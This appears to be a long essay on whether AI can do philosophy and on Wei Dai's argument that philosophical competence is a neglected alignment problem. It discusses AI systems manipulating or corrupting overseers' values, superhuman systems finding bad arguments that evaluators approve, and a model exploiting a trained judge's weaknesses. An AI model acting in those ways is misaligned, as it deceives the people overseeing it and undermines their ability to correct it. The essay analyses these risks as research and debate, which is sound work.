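The decision theory questions are almost too easy now. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent correctly, while random guessing would get 40 per cent. But the score covers only questions with objectively correct answers, and excludes another 130 on matters such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A model that scores well can reason about decision problems that experts already understand. Dai's 2010 puzzle requires something much harder, which is finding a fault in the best available theory.

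Proposing arguments seems to be harder for models than evaluating them. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) gave models simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". In each round, one copy of a model looked for a counterexample and another revised the definition in response. When Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles, it judged 69 per cent of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17 to 30 per cent of those from the sixth round on. In longer games between several models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but their rated accuracy stopped improving after two rounds.

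Good counterexamples naturally become rarer as a definition improves, but these definitions had stopped improving, and many came to look like lists of special cases. Drucker and Mahowald did not test human philosophers over the same number of rounds, so their results do not show that people would do better.

Some of Dai's 2019 premises have therefore held up better than others. It is no longer plausible that models respond to unfamiliar arguments at random. A shortage of data has not stopped them from proposing arguments, though they quickly run out of good ones. His point about hidden states is harder to judge. A model that reasons at length in text changes what it will write next as it goes along, so it has something like the third part of his model. But what human philosophers learn as they think is still mostly unrecorded, because they publish finished arguments, and nothing in the training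 data guarantees that a model will change its mind as they would. In the counterexample game, showing Opus the full history of earlier attempts made almost no difference. With the history, 35 per cent of its counterexamples were valid, compared with 36 per cent without it.

Long reasoning also barely improved models' judgement at first. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error only from 0.090 to 0.086 and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. They guessed that developers had trained models to reason mainly about mathematics and programming, and that the skill did not carry over. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a larger drop in error for Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.065 to 0.050, in a small later test.

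Nobody has yet tested longer philosophical work as systematically. The first *AI Philosophy Competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 and results due in late January 2027. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. In a blog post about the contest, *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Brian Leiter praised the judges but noted that they lean towards technical areas of philosophy, which may suit language models best.

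### Is philosophy just another science?

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than Dai's account suggests. According to the summary in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026), he holds that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. In his view, philosophers who study knowledge are interested in knowledge itself, just as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird". He thinks philosophers make progress through small contributions from thousands of people.

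The post's author inferred that if AI can automate the natural and formal sciences, it can also automate philosophy, because it would already have most of the methods philosophy needs and many copies could work on small problems at the same time. The author still thought Dai was more likely to be right than Williamson.

Dai replied that science has Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction based on the universal prior, and that mathematics has logic and set theory. Both formalisations are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. In his view, people understand what mathematics and science are much better than they understand what philosophy is, which helps them make progress in both fields and make AI better at them. If philosophy is just another science, Williamson has to explain why we understand it so much less well.

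Feedback may matter more than formalisation. Biologists have no formal theory of their method, but they can do experiments. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof without using Solomonoff induction. Even if Williamson is right that philosophers and scientists use similar methods, AI could improve much faster at science because its answers are easier to check.

AI can advance quickly where people can check its work, as it has in mathematics. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues described rapid progress by reasoning models in mathematics and programming, and in 2026 the organisers of the *AI Philosophy Competition* called AI exceptionally capable at both. Cooper and colleagues noted in August 2026 that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can check by experiment or proof. Many philosophical questions are like this, and philosophers often disagree about whether anyone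 has solved one.

### Training for human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, also starts from distributional shift. Philosophers test how a concept such as knowledge or honesty applies to unusual cases, and revise their principles and intuitions until they fit together. Advanced AI will have to extend human concepts to many new cases, and there may be no objectively correct way to do it. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct.

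Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy well from the disposition to do it. An AI might know where people would, on reflection, draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, and still draw it somewhere else. He expects the capability to come by default eventually, since an AI that is better than people at everything will be better at philosophy too. He regards disposition as the main challenge.

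Models already differ in how they weigh duty against outcomes. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas in which duty conflicts with the best outcome. Recent Claude models leaned most strongly towards duty, and Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would violate a duty. This leaning does not make it a better philosopher than a model that favours outcomes.

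Carlsmith's argument about capability is close to being true by definition, and it has little bearing on an AI that surpasses people in most fields but not in philosophy. He accepts that developers may need the capability before it would arrive by itself. To develop it and elicit it reliably, he suggests training AI on excellent human examples, especially of people applying a concept to a real case, and on related skills such as mathematics, law and forecasting. The best human philosophers would evaluate work that they could not have produced themselves. Scalable oversight would then use AI to help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Researchers would also study how models' views change on reflection, and examine the models' internal workings to see whether their reasoning is trustworthy.

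Dai raised five objections in the comments:

1. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and it does not ultimately rest on anything known to be right.
2. A superhumanly capable system could find bad arguments that human evaluators approve of.
3. Scalable oversight has produced unimpressive results so far, and it faces special difficulties in philosophy.
4. An AI may seem competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy.
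5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range, and he found neither option acceptable.

The last objection raises a difficulty for the idea of "human-like" philosophy. Carlsmith recognises that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even after reflection. He compares this to the familiar question of whose values an AI should follow, but the comparison does not resolve the difficulty. Another reader warned against including the search for a fit between principles and intuitions in the definition, because some philosophers reject that method.

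### Letting AI grade AI

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog admits that graders might lose this ability at some level, or that more competent systems might never converge, because the best possible Kantian may be no better or worse than the best possible utilitarian. In a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems can repeatedly evaluate themselves as well as the plan requires.

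The counterexample game shows how the ladder could go wrong at an early step. Five human raters accepted an average of 32 per cent of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human rater and Opus, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. If developers had used Opus's grades to train the next model, they would have rewarded it for many bad counterexamples.

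Human ratings can correct some of this. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. Of the AI-written critiques that experts considered almost worthless, the model gave 29 per cent a score of at least 0.9 before training, and none after training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques. Training also closed about half the gap between the model and Opus 4.8 across all the critiques. The experimenters still expect that a model trained to please such a judge would find ways to exploit its weaknesses. Where the work is beyond human experts, nobody could supply the ratings needed to correct the judge.

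Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, is to train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs. Some would give more weight to intuitions, others to simplicity. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but notes that the best rules for checkable questions may not be the best for philosophical ones, and that answering moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions. These tests also provide no way to choose between two sets of rules that agree on every checkable question and differ only about ethics.

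The tests so far give mixed evidence on whether success carries over. Models that are stronger overall tend to be better at judging critiques. But in August 2026, Cooper and colleagues noted that the models from Anthropic, Google and Meta that did best on many other tests were not those companies' best on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. An ideal agent with the universal prior also poses a difficulty in principle. It would be very hard to beat at forecasting, so it could do extremely well in Shulman's contest, but Dai thought it could never discover what was wrong with its own prior.

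## Dai's case that this is a central and neglected alignment problem

Researchers who work on intent alignment try to make an AI that does what its overseers want. Dai thinks this would not be enough, because an AI and its overseers could agree on a plan and both be wrong about what is worth doing. His argument, which he built up over many posts and comments, has four premises:

1. A good long-term future depends on the answers to hard philosophical questions.
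2. Powerful AI will act on some answer to these questions, or help people to act on theirs.
3. By default, AI will speed up science and engineering more than philosophy.
4. Nobody will be able to undo some of the resulting mistakes.

If all four are true, an AI that faithfully serves its overseers could still help them bring about a disaster. For example, a society might lock in its values before examining them, or lose control of vast resources by bargaining badly with another agent. It might not realise that simulated minds matter morally, and create ones that suffer. Dai points out that nuclear weapons and farmed animals already raise such questions, and that asking intelligent, honest people has not settled them because philosophers disagree.

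Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, listed ways AI could still turn out well. He had named two of them in 2010. People could solve the philosophical problems in advance, or they could find a white-box solution, meaning an explicit understanding of how philosophical reasoning works. A third way was for an AI to learn philosophy from people or from simulations of them. Other people had suggested two more. The world could stop technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and hold a Long Reflection, a period of perhaps thousands or millions of years in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. Or AIs could be corrigible, meaning they accept correction from their users, and protect the users who care about philosophy until those users find the answers. Dai thought competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses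 made it likely that something would go wrong on every route.

The commenter Shmi objected that lists like this tend to reflect a lack of imagination. Shmi gave the example of Soviet physicists, who rejected an approach to particle physics for years because of a mathematical problem that seemed unavoidable. The approach went on to produce the most precise theory in physics, although the mathematics is still inconsistent. Shmi suspected that alignment researchers could also make adequate progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty. Dai replied that he had never called his list complete, and that repeatedly finding only difficult approaches to a problem is evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi agreed that it was some evidence.

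Another reader, William_S, suggested that humanity's descendants might live happy lives without much more philosophy, even if the best possible future depends on questions such as whether we can influence much larger universes than our own. Dai accepted that we had a significant chance of getting lucky this way but did not want to rely on it. William_S concluded that philosophy deserves more effort because so much value is at stake, but did not conclude that a pretty good future is hopeless without it, which seems a fair reading of the first premise. Dai replied that even a pretty good future faces a separate threat, because AI might corrupt the values of the people it serves.

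### Corrupting the people AI serves

Dai had described this danger in December 2018. He compared human values to a machine learning system, which can fail badly under distributional shift. Researchers can fool an image classifier with adversarial examples, inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. Dai suspected that an AI sincerely trying to find out what people most want would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It might produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive, or give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up.

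Other people's AIs might manipulate our values on purpose. Manipulation is fairly easy for an AI to learn, because it can check whether the target has adopted the intended values. Defence is harder, because the defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful discussion. People could cut off all outside contact, but then they would learn nothing from anyone else. Those who are sure of a few simple values would lose little by this isolation, and Dai expected that to give them an advantage over people who are still working out what matters.

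One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and should often notice when something is strange. Explicit reasoning has served humans well in environments very different from the one they evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but noted that they can fail together. He thought cults and Nazism might be cases where people exploited this weakness in others, and he doubted that the check would withstand a much stronger persuader.

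Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about corrigible AI. He thought that if overseers worry about their values changing for the worse and tell the AI so, it should take care not to corrupt them. Dai objected that an AI in a fast-moving world will have many questions for its overseers, and that these questions might corrupt them. He added that if AIs answered to the companies that built them, the leaders of those companies would have enormous power, which could also corrupt them. Shah agreed with the point about power, but suggested that the AI could first help people develop a theory of value corruption and put off any risky questions until the theory was finished.

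### Will philosophy fall behind?

Shah's plan works only if AI is good enough at philosophy to help with such a theory. Dai thought it might not be. Understanding philosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI may speed up technology much more than it helps with that problem. Shah saw no reason why AI would be less able to help just because people had not tried first. He also pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so AI would make matters worse only if it made the gap grow faster than it otherwise would.

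Dai gave two reasons to expect this. Philosophy lacks the experimental feedback that keeps technological research on course, and developers would probably spend more on technical skills because customers want them. Shah expected AI to have roughly the same mixture of abilities as humans, because it seemed likely to develop in a similar way. He added that humans are barely capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve. Dai agreed that AI might acquire philosophical ability for the same unknown reason humans did, but he thought it risky to depend on that, and asked how anyone would know whether the AI's philosophical help was misleading them. Shah accepted that this was a strong argument.

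Later tests of language models give each of them some support, because models now judge philosophical arguments fairly well but still lag where nobody can check the answers.

Dai has since said that his specific reasons for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy are not very strong. He relies more on the burden of proof. To dismiss the problem, you have to be confident that AI, or people working with AI, will find these questions easy, and nobody understands philosophy or future AI well enough to be confident of that. This is a good reason for some people to work on the problem, but a weaker reason for calling it central, because there are many other dangers that nobody can rule out.

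### Why so few people work on it

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai is puzzled that almost nobody has joined him in working on metaphilosophy, and he describes how he came to it. He became interested in science at about 10 and in the philosophy of science at 15. At 20 he thought that Bayesian probability and the universal prior might explain how science works. He took up decision theory at 25 to find out where probability comes from, and metaphilosophy at 35 to find out where decision theory comes from. Each step seemed obvious to him, but he estimated that 90 to 99 per cent of the people who had got that far dropped out at each one. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk that he could find, and nobody had mentioned the problem.

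Dai described the positions of four unnamed people he knew, based mostly on private conversations. Person A expected the first human-level AI to gain a large lead. If aligned, it could quickly create uploads (digital copies of human minds) and leave philosophical questions to them. Person B thought it would not be very hard to make AI philosophically competent and had an idea that seemed almost certain to work, but was too busy to publish or discuss it. Person C kept metaphilosophy in mind while spending most of the time on other safety work. Person D considered the problem important and too neglected, but was better suited to working on intent alignment.

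A's view depends on a particular forecast, and nobody can check B's idea until B publishes it. C and D may well be right about how to spend their own time, but the problem will remain neglected if everyone who takes it seriously reasons as they do.

One commenter, who was building a company, gave a much fuller explanation for staying away from metaphilosophy. The commenter thought the concept was hopelessly broad, because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it, and a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. The commenter also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation.

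Dai asked which philosophical questions this would make clearer, and whether anyone had done it successfully before. The critic answered that people normally solve hard problems through contact with reality, so the exceptions need defending. Physicists build particle accelerators to test their ideas, the critic said, and someone who wants to understand people should build institutions and try to persuade others. Raising money and debating in public had helped the critic make practical decisions and understand his or her own values. But the critic named no traditional philosophical question that anyone had settled this way. The point about feedback also supports Dai's third premise, because AI would also have to do philosophy without feedback.

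The critic also thought there might be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. Another commenter argued that the work would be more urgent if no method were objectively correct, because a more intelligent AI couldn't discover the right one, and people would have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand over decisions. The critic found this reasonable but thought the best way to do that was to improve global coordination, which would first require more time.

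The critic's main practical objection was that metaphilosophy, though important, was less urgent than regulation and AI safety, because without rapid progress on those the critic expected everyone to die soon. Dai replied that extinction is not the worst outcome. Speaking selfishly, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in some narrow technical sense, though he was less sure how the two compared from an impartial point of view. He also thought metaphilosophy was the AI-related subject he was least likely to do harm by studying. The critic disagreed about strategy but respected this last reason.

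In a separate discussion, another critic said that work on metaphilosophy needs a much narrower aim than solving every problem or finding a perfect foundation for everything. Otherwise, people might use the lack of a solution to justify very costly policies, such as a pause in AI development, without first showing why the problem has to be solved. This critic thought that philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value, partly through trade between people with different moral views. Someone replied that if you narrow the question too early, you end up back with the strategies you wanted an alternative to, and that at least one person in AI safety could surely work on this full time. A researcher could meet both requests by studying how to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, which is a definite question and close to the centre of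 Dai's concern.

Dai's claim that the problem is neglected is less true than it was in 2023. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* proposes preparing AIs to reason about complex, high-stakes philosophical subjects. Researchers have since built tests of philosophical reasoning, and in June 2026 Forethought interviewed Dai about whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. But most of this work aims to make AI better at philosophy, and very few people are trying to understand what philosophy is.

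### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Dai later explained the neglect in terms of legibility. A safety problem is legible if the people who decide whether to build or release an AI can understand it and see why it matters. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he argued that making illegible problems legible matters more than solving problems directly. If a company is holding back an AI because of a problem its leaders understand, solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to address problems they haven't noticed. If someone solves an illegible problem, the company probably won't use the solution.

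Dai's *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) lists the problems he had tried to explain over the years, including metaethics, metaphilosophy and the corruption of human values. He felt some hopelessness about making people understand all of them, and hoped that future AI advisers might help. But many of the problems are philosophical, and Dai fears that these advisers will lack the philosophical competence they would need.

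One reader argued that the best way to rank these problems is to ask how each could cause a catastrophe even if the AI is corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. The reader thought that the longer a problem goes without a clear account of this, the more likely it is that leaving it unsolved would do little harm. Another reader doubted that understanding would help, because AI companies would not use even a complete solution to metaphilosophy if the market did not reward them for it. Dai replied that he was very worried about this too. He wanted to override market pressure through regulation and international agreements, whereas the reader wanted to spread power over AI more widely.

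Dai's plan A is to pause or stop AI development, and improving AI's philosophical competence is part of his plan B. He worries that plan B might make AI more capable in general, since philosophy needs precise reasoning and an ability to notice confusion, which are useful for almost everything. He also worries that it might only make AI look more competent and give people a false sense of security.

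### Taking only the next few steps

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory right. But he denies that people have to answer them now, or even know what procedure would answer them. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing where the whole path leads, and that this has always been humanity's situation. He wants AIs that follow instructions, do not go rogue, and strengthen civilisation's processes for dealing with later problems.

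He gives several reasons why philosophical mistakes are often survivable. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill everyone or copy itself out of its developers' control. If it is unsure about a hard case, it can often ask. Unusual cases may also matter less because of what makes them unusual. For example, if you value life, you may not care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation counts as alive. People already make philosophical mistakes all the time, and such a mistake is an existential catastrophe only if it puts humanity permanently on the wrong path.

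Manipulation is his main exception. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, yet philosophers poorly understand where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but emotional rhetoric is harder to judge. A superintelligent AI would be far better than any parent or advertiser at predicting how people react, so it would constantly face cases with no good human precedent. It could not always ask people for guidance either. It might know that they would approve a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way, so its choice of description would determine their answer.

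This is close to the danger Dai described in 2018, and it provides the kind of catastrophe story his reader asked for. It also complicates Carlsmith's plan to first build AIs that do not go rogue, then use them to help with the subtler philosophical problems. The AIs that help with this research could manipulate the researchers, so those AIs would need an adequate understanding of manipulation from the start. Carlsmith admits that this problem is more urgent than, say, policy on space colonisation. He still expects people to make progress on it while building more capable AI, whereas Dai would rather they stopped building it.

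### The Long Self-Correction

Dai's reason for stopping is that he does not trust humans to build or oversee powerful AI, or to be what it is aligned to. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), he complained that calls for a pause do not say how long it should last or what it is for. The idea of a Long Reflection seemed to him to suggest that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. He proposed a longer process, which might fail, to correct the following flaws:

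- No moral framework works well, whether it is based on outcomes, duties or virtues.
- People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
- They do not realise how bad they are. Dai's examples include FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.
- Morality in practice is a kind of status game, and in most places it discourages careful thought.
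- People care a great deal about power and status, which they can gain only at one another's expense, but seldom discuss this when planning for the future.
- They are easy to manipulate, for example through flattery, hero worship or plausible philosophical arguments.
- They do not understand the nature of philosophy, so they do not know how to fix many of these flaws even in principle.
- They underestimate how serious and connected the flaws are, and put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obedient or getting the right people to win the race to build it.

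Dai chose flaws that seemed hard to fix even with help from AI or with more intelligent humans. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment about planning for a good future, Dai wrote that solving problems like these seems to require at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, with so convincing an account of how to reflect on values that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

Dai's main hope rests on the progress humanity has made on these flaws over a very long time. If people preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and let nobody gain the power to end it permanently, it may continue until they can justifiably reshape the universe. But he still calls the progress mysterious, as he did in 2010. If nobody knows what caused it, nobody can be sure which conditions to preserve, or whether a world that had stopped developing powerful technology would still have them.

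One commenter doubted that any method of reflection would reliably lead people to what they really value. The result might depend on whether you read Western or Eastern philosophy first, and people usually discover their mistakes when others point them out. The commenter recommended giving society more time, not pursuing any set of values to extremes, and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

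Toby Ord, the philosopher who argued for a Long Reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), agreed with so much of Dai's post that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He had always imagined the Long Reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics and religion have improved morality over thousands of years. It would also include learning the scientific facts about what humanity can achieve. But Ord was not fully convinced, and was not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" meaningful. One way would be to compare people with the task they face, and to say they are bad at philosophy in the relevant sense if they are likely to make irreversible decisions before they find their mistakes.

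Dai thought he and Ord still differed about the order of the steps. In *The Precipice*, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of permanently destroying its potential is low and stays low, and then begins the Long Reflection. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only once the correction is largely complete. Even with every other danger removed, people could settle on the wrong values, or become overconfident and end the reflection too early, and either mistake could be permanent. By Ord's definition, such mistakes are existential risks, so humanity would not be secure while they remained likely. Ord could still put security first if institutions could prevent irreversible decisions before anyone had solved the philosophical problems. Dai doubts they could, because the people running them would have the same flaws as everyone else.
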